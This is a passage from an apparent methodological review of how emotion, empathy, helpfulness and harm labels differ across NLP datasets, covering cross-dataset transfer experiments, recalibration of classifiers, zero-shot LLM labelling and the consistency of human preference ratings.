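Researchers can't measure agreement in a dataset that has only one rating per text, but they can run a transfer experiment, in which they train a model on that dataset and test it on texts that other people labelled. If the "fear" labels in two datasets measure the same construct, a model trained to detect fear on the first should also do well on the second. Researchers usually compare its performance with that of a model trained on other texts from the second dataset.

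A model may do badly on a second dataset even if the labels in both datasets mean the same thing, because the datasets can differ in other ways. A model trained on film subtitles may do badly on Reddit slang. If fear is rare in the first dataset and common in the second, the model will mark too few texts as fearful. Models can also transfer well when neither dataset's labels are valid. If the annotators of both datasets rated longer messages as more distressed, a classifier that had learned only message length would do well on both.

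### How much models usually lose

Klinger (2026), in *The BamNLP Emotion Hub*, collected 48 English and German emotion datasets, trained small models on them and tested the models on one another's datasets. Each model's macro-F1 (the average F1 over the labels) is reported as a percentage of the macro-F1 achieved by the model trained on the dataset being tested. With XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, the median was 65% when both datasets contained the same kind of text and 53% when they did not. Models thus typically lost about a third of the performance even when the kind of text was the same. Two sets of tweets, for example, can still differ in topics, base rates and annotation guidelines.

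One of Klinger's comparisons comes closer to isolating the effect of the label. The dataset GoodNewsEveryone has two sets of emotion labels for the same news headlines, one for the people in the story and one for its readers. On readers' emotions, a model trained on the first set reached 49% of the score of a model trained on the second. On the emotions of people in the story, the reader model reached 37% of the other model's score. Topic and writing style can't explain these losses because the headlines are the same, but differences in how often each emotion appears could. For example, a story about an angry politician may leave most readers feeling something other than anger. The reader model was also very weak on its own labels (a macro-F1 of 0.17), so small changes in its score would change the percentages a lot.

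Ratings of valence (pleasantness) and arousal (activation) transferred much better than emotion categories, with models keeping 86% to 90% of their performance. Part of this advantage may come from the metric. Klinger scored these models by correlation, which ignores any constant difference between two datasets' scales, while F1 depends on where the cut-off lies. But models that predict appraisals (how a person evaluates an event, such as how much control they had over it) kept only 61% to 64% on the same correlation measure. Dataset builders therefore seem to have measured valence and arousal in fairly similar ways, which helps developers who need only those two ratings.

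### Four ways in which two labels can be related

An overall transfer score can't distinguish a change of threshold from a change of meaning. Öhman and Koufakou designed their study of "fear" and other shared labels to tell the two apart. The study includes GoEmotions, BRIGHTER and XED, a set of English film subtitles labelled with Plutchik's eight emotions. All three datasets have labels for anger, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

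The researchers used two setups. In the first, a single RoBERTa-base encoder turned each text into numbers, and three small final layers, called heads, turned those numbers into a probability for each label. There was one head for each dataset. Because all three heads scored the same texts through the same encoder, any difference between two heads' "fear" scores for a text had to come from what the heads had learned. In the second, the researchers trained a separate model on each dataset and applied it to the test texts of the other two. Each setup gives 30 comparisons, one for each of the five labels in each of the six ordered pairs of datasets.

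To describe how two models' scores are related, the study uses log-odds:

ℓ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and the log-odds rise without limit as the probability approaches 1. If p_A and p_B are the probabilities that models A and B give to the same text for the same label, there are four levels of equivalence, from strongest to weakest:

| Level | Relationship | How the scores differ |
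|---|---|---|
| L1, intercept | ℓ(p_B) = ℓ(p_A) + b | By a constant shift |
| L2, positive affine | ℓ(p_B) = aℓ(p_A) + b, with a > 0 | By a shift and a stretch |
| L3, monotonic | p_B = g(p_A), where g always increases | By an uneven rescaling that keeps the order of texts |
| L4, ordering divergence | No increasing g fits adequately | In which texts rank higher |

Base rates alone can produce the first relationship. Suppose 10% of the texts in dataset A carry the label "fear" and 50% of those in dataset B do, but fearful texts look the same in both, and so do the other texts. The expected shift is then

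b = ℓ(0.50) − ℓ(0.10) = 0 − (−2.20) = 2.20

If model A gives a text a 0.25 probability of being fearful, its log-odds are −1.10. Adding 2.20 gives model B's log-odds of 1.10, or a probability of 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, model A would label the text not fearful and model B would label it fearful, although the models differ only in their estimates of how common fear is.

At levels 1 to 3, both models rank the texts in the same order, so a developer can convert one model's scores into the other's. No such conversion exists at level 4. Psychologists make a similar distinction when they test measurement invariance. However, Öhman and Koufakou make no formal claim about invariance, and they use the levels as reference points without assigning every comparison to one.

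Most of the mismatch in scale was a simple shift. On average, two heads for the same label gave probabilities 0.193 apart. A shift calculated only from how common the label was in each training set reduced this gap to 0.096, and the best shift fitted to the heads' scores reduced it to 0.076. The more flexible second and third levels reduced it only slightly further, to 0.072 and 0.069. Rank correlations between the heads averaged 0.756, and only three of the 30 were below 0.50.

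### Fear and surprise

Fear, the earlier example of a jingle, is the clearest case of a difference in scale. The BRIGHTER head marked 70.8% of BRIGHTER's test texts as fearful and the GoEmotions head marked 7.6%, yet their scores had a rank correlation of 0.897. GoEmotions' separate "nervousness" label, which might absorb milder cases of fear, explains almost none of this gap. When the researchers took the higher of GoEmotions' fear and nervousness probabilities for each text, the average gap to the BRIGHTER head stayed at 0.517. When they treated the two as independent and calculated the probability that at least one applied, the gap fell only to 0.507, and the rank agreement got slightly worse. The rule that GoEmotions raters had to choose "neutral" when unsure may have contributed, but nobody has tested that here.

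Agreement about fear was weaker on GoEmotions' own texts, where the rank correlation was 0.609. A monotonic conversion still cut the average gap between the heads from 0.377 to 0.012. But fear is rare in GoEmotions, so its head gives most comments a probability close to zero. A conversion that pushes nearly every score towards zero will therefore produce a small average gap, even if it gets the few fearful comments wrong.

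For surprise, the heads ranked the texts in different orders. The lowest rank correlation, 0.329, was between the XED and BRIGHTER heads on BRIGHTER's texts. Even the best monotonic conversion between their scores left a gap about three times as large as the difference between repeated training runs of the same head. The sentence "My eye is black, my head hurts, but I'm happy, I won" ranked near the 77th percentile for surprise with the XED head and near the 5th with the BRIGHTER head. "After we moved, they stopped immediately" ranked near the 16th percentile with the XED head and near the 89th with the BRIGHTER head.

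Where the two heads disagreed, BRIGHTER's annotators mostly agreed with the BRIGHTER head, as one would expect. They had marked surprise in 64% of the 103 texts that the BRIGHTER head placed in its top quarter and the XED head placed in its bottom quarter, compared with 29% of all the test texts. Where the placements were reversed, they had marked it in only one of 28 texts. The disagreement is therefore not just noise in the scores, but it doesn't mean that XED's labels are wrong. The two groups of annotators may have attended to different things, or surprise may take different forms in film scripts and social-media posts.

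The main limit of the same-text comparison is that the heads were trained on different texts as well as different labels. Even when they score the same texts, differences in their scores could come from either or both. To isolate the effect of the labels, researchers would need to have the same texts annotated under both sets of guidelines and train a model on each version.

### What recalibration repairs

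Agreement between two heads doesn't guarantee that either one matches the annotators, so the second setup compares transferred models with the labels themselves. Öhman and Koufakou measured errors with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the annotators applied the label and 0 if they did not. The score divides into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

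The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends only on how common the label is. If 30% of texts carry it, a model that always predicts 0.30 has a Brier score of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. Miscalibration is the error that a better conversion of the model's scores to probabilities would remove. Discrimination is the improvement from giving higher scores to texts that carry the label. If a well-calibrated model has a Brier score of 0.11 on these texts, its discrimination is 0.21 − 0.11 = 0.10. A transferred model that still has a Brier score of 0.16 after the best possible recalibration has a discrimination of 0.05, half as much.

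In the study, transferred models had an average Brier score 0.112 higher than the test dataset's own model. Miscalibration accounted for 0.088 of this and lost discrimination for 0.024. The datasets' own models had little discrimination to begin with, so the loss of 0.024 was 55.3% of what they achieved. Transferred models lost at least half of the discrimination in 22 of the 30 comparisons, and 81.7% overall for surprise. BRIGHTER's own model reached an AUC of 0.884 for surprise, so the label wasn't especially hard to learn, but the models from GoEmotions and XED reached only 0.641 and 0.659 on it.

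Discrimination often fell sharply even when rank agreement between the heads was high. In 15 of the 23 comparisons with agreement of at least 0.70, it fell by half or more. Two models can rank texts similarly overall and both miss the differences that a particular group of annotators cared about. A developer who checks only that two emotion classifiers correlate well could easily overlook this loss.

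Recalibration adjusts a model's scores to a new dataset without retraining the model. The results show how much each method reduced the extra error:

| Correction | Average extra Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
| Shift calculated from the two base rates | 0.055 |
| Shift fitted to labelled texts | 0.031 |
| Shift and stretch (Platt scaling) | 0.029 |
| Any increasing curve (isotonic regression) | 0.023 |

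If the developer knows how common each label is in both datasets, adjusting for the difference removes half of the extra error. Fitting the shift to labelled texts from the new dataset removes about 72%. The most flexible method leaves 0.023 of the extra error, close to the 0.024 due to lost discrimination. This is expected, because rescaling the scores cannot improve how they rank the texts. Estimating the new base rates from unlabelled texts made the errors slightly worse.

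Labelling a few texts to recalibrate a classifier before reusing it may therefore be worthwhile. For XED, about 50 random examples worked nearly as well as the full set available for recalibration. GoEmotions required more, because small random samples often contained no example of a rare emotion. However, 25 texts were almost enough when they included examples both with and without the emotion. For BRIGHTER, additional examples hardly helped.

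The Brier score can make a repair look better than it is when a label is rare. A shift removed nearly all the extra error of the BRIGHTER models on GoEmotions, which fell from 0.172 to 0.008. But these models still couldn't find the right comments, as their F1 shows:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1, original cut-off | F1, new cut-off | F1, test dataset's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XED | BRIGHTER | 0.023 | 0.562 | 0.702 |
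| GoEmotions | BRIGHTER | 0.253 | 0.582 | 0.702 |
| BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | 0.115 | 0.243 | 0.569 |
| XED | GoEmotions | 0.171 | 0.169 | 0.569 |

A new cut-off raised the XED model's score on BRIGHTER well above its initial 0.023, but did not improve the same model's score on GoEmotions. If a label applies to one comment in 100, a model can give every comment a probability near 0.01 and get a very low Brier score without identifying any of the comments that have the label. Anyone who reuses a classifier to find rare emotions should therefore also check F1 or a similar measure.

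### When the choice of dataset changes the answer

Researchers often use emotion classifiers to compare groups of texts, and they might hope the errors cancel out in the averages. Öhman and Koufakou tested this on two collections of English tweets from a 2018 competition, 6,837 from 2016 and 4,144 from 2017. None of the heads had been trained on these tweets. The researchers ranked all the tweets by each head's score, so that differences in scale would not matter, and compared the average percentiles for the two years.

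The head trained on BRIGHTER scored the 2016 tweets higher on surprise by 2.4 percentile points, while the head trained on XED scored the 2017 tweets higher by 1.5 points. Both 95% intervals excluded zero. The GoEmotions head showed almost no difference, and the competition's own annotators labeled surprise only 0.3 percentage points more often in 2016. A study of whether people grew more or less surprised between the two years could have reached either conclusion, depending on which dataset was used to train its classifier.

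The example is real but fragile. It appears only after the scores are converted to ranks, whereas in the raw averages 2016 is slightly ahead on all three heads. The differences are small, and surprise is the only one of the five labels with a clear reversal. The intervals also don't account for the number of comparisons or for variation between training runs. When the three datasets were compared with each other, the direction depended on the head in eight of 15 cases. Five of those reversals disappeared after the conversion to ranks, so differences in scale had caused them. The safest conclusion is that anyone reporting a small difference between groups should repeat the analysis with a classifier trained on other data.

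### Pooling labels with the same name

Developers who want more training data often merge datasets and treat every "fear" label as the same. When Öhman and Koufakou did this with their three datasets, macro-F1 over each dataset's full list of emotions changed as follows:

| Training | BRIGHTER | GoEmotions | XED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dataset alone | 0.713 | 0.468 | 0.598 |
| All three, one output per label name | 0.672 | 0.418 | 0.591 |
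| All three, separate heads | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.595 |

Separate heads removed the loss on BRIGHTER, so the shared outputs seem to have caused it. On GoEmotions, separate heads recovered only 0.014 of the 0.050 lost, so most of the loss probably came from something else, such as the change in the mixture of texts. XED hardly changed.

The drop in performance can be even smaller with a larger collection of datasets. Klinger trained one model on all the hub's human-annotated datasets, using a common set of emotion labels. Its average macro-F1 on 27 sets of labels was 0.514, compared with 0.523 for models trained on each dataset alone. A version that also received a marker for whose emotion the label described (the writer's, a reader's or that of a person in the text) reached 0.526. When Klinger left a dataset out of the training, the joint model's score on it fell from 89% to 69% of the score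 of the dataset's own model, but a typical model trained on one other dataset reached only 54%.

Pooling therefore seems to work well for unfamiliar texts but poorly for reproducing one dataset's labels. The improvement might come from the variety of writing or from averaging out peculiarities in how each dataset defines an emotion. The reason may not matter much to a developer, but the joint model's "surprise" scores blend definitions that differed sharply in the comparison of XED and BRIGHTER, which matters to anyone who reports those scores as a measurement.

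### Eighteen empathy tasks

Empathy datasets often differ even in the names of their labels, so a transfer experiment has to compare tasks that share only a general subject. In *The Practical Impacts of Theoretical Constructs on Empathy Modeling*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) asked whether how researchers define and label empathy affects how much training on one task helps with another. The figures below come from the study's preprint, *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, which covers 18 tasks from nine English datasets, including the news-reaction essays, EPITOME and EmpatheticDialogues. Other tasks concern condolences on Reddit, counselling techniques in mental health forums, and supportive tweets between India and Pakistan.

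The researchers again used RoBERTa-base but transferred it differently. They left its original parameters unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of added layers, on a first task. They then put a second adapter on top, trained it on the target task's labels, and compared the result with a model trained on the target task alone. The 18 tasks form 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. Because the model always learns from the target's labels, the experiment measures whether earlier training on a related task helps, not whether the first label can replace the second.

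Two authors rated each task from 1 to 5 on how detailed its definition of empathy was, how directly its labels captured the parts of that definition (correspondence), and how suitable the situation was for observing empathy. The condolence task shows why the first two need separate ratings. Both raters gave its definition a 5 because it rests on a theory with six dimensions, such as who was responsible for the situation and how much control the person had over it. But its annotators had to combine all six into a single empathy score, so its correspondence received only a 2. The raters agreed well on definition and correspondence (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 and 0.83) and less well on suitability (0.46).

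The researchers also discussed the tasks and sorted them into three groups of six:

| Group | What the label captures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Specific parts of a defined construct | Counselling behaviours; the intent behind an empathetic reply; writers' scores on Batson's scale |
| Abstract | A broad summary of the construct | The condolence rating; EPITOME's three levels for each mechanism |
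| Adjacent | Something related to empathy | The emotion in a conversation; whether the speaker or listener wrote a line |

Some of these decisions are debatable. Many researchers would call EPITOME direct because it separates emotional reactions from interpretations and explorations. The study counts it as abstract because an outside reader rated each mechanism only as none, weak or strong. The researchers acknowledge that others could not easily reproduce the grouping.

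Earlier training rarely produced significant improvements, and significant losses were much rarer. Training first on a direct task produced the most improvements and the fewest losses, but only when the target task was direct or adjacent. No abstract task improved. When the researchers halved the target's training data to see whether a related task could replace the missing half, performance was most likely to drop on direct targets. Lahnala's (2025) dissertation, *Operationalizing Empathic and Supportive Communication in Natural Language Processing*, describes the overall result as "little to no transferability".

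To see what did predict the outcome, the researchers trained a statistical model to estimate the change in performance for each pair of tasks. They then shuffled one piece of information at a time and measured how much worse the estimates became. Shuffling the definition ratings reduced R² (the share of variance explained) by 0.40, and shuffling the correspondence ratings reduced it by 0.29. The reductions were 0.23 for the source of the data, 0.18 for the type of text or conversation, 0.11 for suitability, and only 0.03 for the number of training examples. Shuffling the similarity of the texts in the two datasets had almost no effect.

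This is the most direct evidence so far that how well a construct is defined affects a model in practice. The study's conclusion that the field needs precise, multidimensional definitions is sensible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than the ranking suggests. Shuffling a rating shows that it helps predict the outcome, not that a better definition improves the outcome. The direction of the effect is inferred from comparing the three groups, and in that comparison *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* finds no substantial evidence that direct tasks are more useful for building new resources. The 306 pairs also come from only 18 tasks, and the researchers split the pairs at random to test the statistical model. Pairs with the same target could therefore appear on both sides of the split, so the ratings may have worked partly by identifying particular tasks.

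A few results look more like training problems than differences between constructs. After training first on EPITOME's explorations, F1 on the 32 emotions of EmpatheticDialogues fell from 0.39 to 0.04, while after training first on any other task it stayed between 0.36 and 0.38. Percentage changes that extreme could considerably affect an analysis of what predicts transfer. The scores for the news-reaction essays are also strange. Predictions from the model trained only on these essays had a correlation of 0.92 with the writers' empathy ratings, whereas the more specialised model of Hasan and colleagues reached 0.58 and 0.63. The two studies may have used different test texts, but a gap this large needs an explanation.

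Two tasks from the counselling dataset also show that training on one task first may not improve results on another, even when the two measure closely related things. One labels sentences with 14 behaviours, such as open questions and confrontation. The other groups the same behaviours into two categories, according to whether they follow the principles of motivational interviewing, a counselling style. The texts for both come from the same forums. Yet training on the 14 behaviours first gave an F1 of 0.82 on the second task, compared with 0.83 without it. Apparently, the model could learn everything useful from the second task's own labels.

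Training a model first to predict empathy in the news-reaction essays improved its predictions of distress in the same essays more than any other first task did, raising the correlation from 0.71 to 0.85. Both scores come from the same people's answers about the same articles, so shared texts and response habits could have helped as much as any relationship between empathy and distress.

### Large models that receive instructions

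All the small models above learned what a label means from examples. A large language model can instead label texts from a written instruction, without any training on the dataset. In October 2025, this approach still performed worse in many studies than a small model trained for the task, but recent results are much better.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) compares systems without task-specific training to models trained on labelled datasets, using ten social-media datasets in five languages. Every text had to be labelled as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The three best systems without task-specific training, which included OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna, had a macro-F1 8 to 15 points higher than small models trained on a different dataset (a point is 0.01). On average, they scored only about one point lower than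 models trained on the test dataset itself, though the test sets were too small to rule out a gap of four or five points. Rewording the instructions changed the results by only about one point. Asking a capable model now looks clearly better than using a classifier trained on another dataset.

The datasets may still disagree about the emotions despite these results. The researchers removed texts with more than one of the four emotions and made every system choose exactly one. Choosing between fear and joy doesn't require deciding how much fear a text must express to count as fearful, and differences over that threshold caused most of the disagreement between the BRIGHTER and GoEmotions heads. The averages also hide differences of up to 22 points in favor of either approach on single datasets. Training on the dataset won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions. GoEmotions is the largest of the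 ten datasets, so its own model had the most training examples, but its labels may also reflect annotation habits that an instruction doesn't convey.

Klinger's tests of large models support the second possibility, at least for some labels. On anger, fear, joy and sadness, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 averaged 0.65 without training on the datasets, slightly above the 0.63 average of the small models trained on each one. On the full set of shared labels, the three largest models reached a median of 89% to 92% of the small models' scores. They did worst on "no emotion", where F1 was 0.17 to 0.26 lower, and were also weaker on trust and surprise. Klinger attributes this to differences between datasets in the boundaries of "no emotion" and "surprise", which a prompt hardly conveys. Models with 32 to 120 billion parameters scored only two or three points higher than the best model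 with 8 to 12 billion.

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 internally represents emotions in similar ways across eight datasets that differ in language and writing style. If so, large models may represent fear in a fairly stable way that doesn't depend on one dataset. This is compatible with the disagreement between classifiers, because a shared scale from less to more fearful doesn't determine how fearful a text must be before annotators label it as fear. The finding is harder to reconcile with the results for surprise, where the classifiers ranked the texts differently.

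Fine-tuning a large generative model on one emotion dataset can improve its results on others, even though the training may replace its general concept of an emotion with that dataset's version. *VoxEmo* (2026) tested models that take speech as input. Fine-tuning Qwen2-Audio on one dataset gave better results on other datasets than the best prompt without fine-tuning in 11 of 12 cases. In one of the larger gains, training on MELD raised macro-F1 on CREMA-D from about 69 to 86.6 out of 100, compared with 91.1 after training on CREMA-D itself.

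Training the second model, Audio Flamingo 3, on CREMA-D or IEMOCAP lowered its scores on MELD and MSP-Podcast by 5.7 to 9.5 points, although it gained slightly when trained on either CREMA-D or IEMOCAP and tested on the other. Unsuitable training settings may have caused some of the losses. The gains for Qwen2-Audio are weak evidence that a chatbot fine-tuned on written "fear" or "empathy" would show similar gains across datasets, because speech also carries emotion in the voice, which may transfer more easily than wording.

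## What studies of preference ratings show about helpfulness, harm and empathy

Even labels such as "fear" and "surprise" can differ in meaning between datasets, and the labels used to train chatbots are much broader. Preference data usually record whether a response was helpful, harmful or simply better than another. Most of the studies below analyse people's ratings of chatbot responses or users' prompts, and a few also trained reward models.

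### What annotators are asked

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes the full guidelines for a dataset of 21,362 rated responses. Annotators in the United States scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines define helpfulness as how useful and helpful the response is, and add "overall quality rating" in brackets. In one worked example, the user asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets a 4 for helpfulness and "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" gets a 3, although both get a 4 for correctness.

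The same guidelines define safety as pass or fail. A response fails if it contains hate speech, promotes illegal activities or includes any curse word, so a friendly joke with a swear word gets the same label as instructions for a burglary.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave people no guidelines on what makes a response good. Their 1,500 participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on topics the participants chose. They rated each response by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. In the PluriHarms dataset, people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, so the label describes the user's request, not the model's answer.

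Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a reward model's scores.) A reply to the message about the father in hospital could easily be one of these without the others. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports a small sign of this in a list of reasons for preferring one response to another. "More understanding" tended to appear with "more empathetic" (a correlation of 0.42), but slightly less often than expected with "more actionable" (−0.14).

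Ideas of helpfulness may also vary between countries. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the predecessor of HelpSteer2, notes as a limitation that its ratings probably reflect what people in the United States consider helpful.

### Asking the same person twice

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether preference ratings measure preferences at all. They start from research on opinion surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question twice, some time apart, often gave barely related answers. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion. Some instability is normal even in simple ratings. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) cites a study by Jasberg and Sizov in which 65% of users changed their rating when they rated the same item again soon afterward.

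Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two preference datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They used sentence embeddings to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

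PRISM participants rated responses, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same response. In the others, one response may have been better. The paper also states that a typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. It is much closer to the 55% that the researchers found in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool probably includes different models' answers to the same prompt, which people are supposed to score differently.

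The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from 100 people's ratings of seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged three of the prompt pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. In each of the other four, they judged one prompt to be more harmful, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to a cat. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 pairs of ratings for these four differed by more than 15 points in the expected direction. The total of 240 inconsistent pairs includes these 106, even though they match the researchers' judgments about which prompt was more harmful.

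A stricter count avoids this problem. On the equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request to override a reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. On the other four pairs, 7.9% of ratings put the less harmful prompt ahead by more than 15 points. Together, these inconsistencies account for 78 of 673 ratings (11.6%). That is still a lot of unstable judgements about harm, but a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and seven pairs can't represent harmful requests in general.

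### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types, according to how much they reveal about what a person values. They applied the types to 44 PRISM cases in which one person had given scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt:

| Type | What the researchers think happened | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
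|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person had no view but had to give a rating | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | 14 | A non-committal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 |
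| Genuine preference | The person had a real view that was not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected these 44 cases because the scores disagreed, so the table leaves out people who rated a response the same way twice. The single case in the last row therefore does not mean that genuine preferences are rare.

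The types also depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could not think of any preference that might apply. They acknowledge that nobody can observe the annotators' thoughts and that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently.

Some of the cases may have more ordinary explanations in PRISM's design. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of ratings at exactly 50, the score the software stores if a participant never moves the slider. Several of the published examples, including the greeting, have a score of 50. Participants also saw up to four responses at once in the first turn of a conversation, so a plain greeting may have received a low score because a livelier one appeared beside it. The analysis matched the prompt, the response and the model, but not the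 other responses on the screen.

### Removing the inconsistent raters

Inconsistent ratings would do less damage if they scattered evenly around the consistent ones. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms with a different measure. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected if the same number of their ratings were picked at random

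A value near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as they do across all prompts. People with below-median inconsistency rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than the others did. Across annotators, inconsistency and average harm rating correlated at −0.65. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts.

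This would matter a great deal for a safety filter, but the measure has doubtful validity because some prompts within a theme are worse than others. An annotator who gives every animal-cruelty prompt an 80 and every privacy prompt a 20 has an inconsistency of 0. An annotator who gives mild prompts a 20 and severe prompts an 80 in both themes has an inconsistency of about 1, the same as someone who answers at random. Yet the second annotator is also consistent, and is arguably paying closer attention. Filtering by this measure could therefore remove annotators who distinguish between degrees of harm and keep those who react only to the topic.

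In a simulation in the same paper, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view, as a developer with a small budget might. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators changed the labels of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Some labels evidently depend on who rates the prompt, but none of these results establishes which group was right about harm.

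Developers could not easily avoid the problem by recruiting different people, because age, gender, education, politics and several psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in how inconsistent people's ratings were. The researchers did not retrain a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they say it is an open question whether doing so would improve the model.

### Annotators who are consistent about different things

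Asking annotators the same questions again cannot reveal that one of them consistently applies an unintended meaning. Suppose two annotators rate two replies to the hospital message for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The first reply lists local services for carers in a businesslike tone, and the second is comforting but contains no information. The annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative gives the first reply a 5 and the second a 1, while the annotator who takes it to mean supportive does the reverse. Both give the same scores when they rate the replies again a month later.

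Both annotators would get excellent results on a consistency check, but each reply has an average score of 3, the same as a mediocre reply. If the annotators chose between the replies instead, each reply would win once, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to score them equally. It could not learn that each reply is very good at one thing and bad at another.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for such cases, including interviews about how annotators understand the question and differential item functioning analysis, which tests whether groups who answer similarly overall respond differently to one item. If two people understand "helpful" in the same way but want different things from a chatbot, a developer might reasonably personalise it. If they understand the word differently, the developer should change the question.

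### Would averaging or a better noise model be enough?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some inconsistencies in ratings depend systematically on the wording of a prompt, so aggregating many ratings may not remove them. This is their response to the objection that inconsistencies average out when a dataset has enough ratings.

Their three pairs of equivalent prompts suggest that both sides are partly right. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but averaging removed almost all of the difference, giving 48.2 and 49.3. Two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6.2. The two reactor prompts averaged 79.6 and 64.7, and adding more annotators of the same kind would probably not close that gap. A classifier trained on these ratings could learn that one wording is safer than the other. But the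 annotators may have seen a real difference, since only the higher-rated prompt mentions ignoring alarms.

Statisticians already have models for this kind of noise. A reward model can include a separate setting for each annotator, for example, to adjust for how leniently each person scores. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge these models but argue that different types of response need different treatment, because a rating from someone with no opinion contains no information about values, while a rating that depends on wording contains some if the wording stays the same. They also argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to errors that lean in one direction.

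That last point is weaker than the rest of their answer. A noise model with a separate setting for each annotator can account for general leniency, and leniency matters less when annotators compare two responses, because someone who scores everything 10 points lower still ranks them in the same order. But no noise model can be used to determine from the scores alone whether the lenient annotators are too lenient or the strict ones too strict. Finding out whether two annotators mean different things by "helpful" also requires further questions.

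Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inattention alone does not explain their results, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the content and wording of prompts. They accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other preference datasets or how much it affects the finished models.

### Why scores for different qualities rise together

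Some developers collect ratings of several qualities instead of one overall judgement. This helps only if annotators can tell the qualities apart. In HelpSteer2, the scores had the following agreement between annotators (weighted kappa) and correlation with helpfulness:

| Attribute | Agreement | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.79 | |
| Correctness | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.43 | 0.50 |
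| Complexity | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.55 | 0.06 |

Helpfulness and correctness share 89% of their variance. One possible reason is that the two labels require nearly the same judgement. The guidelines partly support this explanation. A response earns a 4 for correctness only if it gives everything the prompt requested with no necessary details missing, which is also a fair description of a helpful answer.

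Another possible explanation is that a general impression of quality influences both scores, the halo effect that Thorndike suspected in ratings of teachers. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* describes how evaluators confuse fluent text with truthful text for this reason. Correcting the 0.94 correlation for unreliability gives some evidence of a halo effect. If each published score is roughly an average of three annotators' ratings, its reliability is about 0.92, and the corrected correlation is about 1.03. A true correlation cannot exceed 1, so the two scores probably share errors, as expected when the same person gives both.

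The qualities may also really occur together. A model that knows more will tend to give answers that are both more accurate and more useful, and accuracy is part of what makes an answer helpful. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), users rated seven models, and over 776 individual conversations their ratings of understanding correlated with overall satisfaction at 0.67. When the ratings were averaged for each model, the correlation rose to 0.95, partly because averaging removes noise and partly because better models tend to be better at most things. Naturalness was more independent, correlating with effectiveness at 0.53 over individual conversations.

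A researcher could separate these explanations by rewriting accurate answers clumsily without changing any facts. If only the fluency scores fell, fluency and correctness would be distinct qualities that normally occur together. If the correctness scores also fell, annotators would be applying a general impression or treating the two words as synonyms. Having different people rate each quality would remove errors that come from one person's mood or taste, but not an impression that most readers share.

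Correlations between ratings also depend on which responses are rated. Coherence correlated with helpfulness at 0.63 in the original HelpSteer and at 0.50 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger models, which wrote coherently nearly all the time. An incoherent answer would still be useless, but the average coherence score in HelpSteer2 was 3.64 out of 4, so coherence could hardly explain why some responses were more helpful than others.

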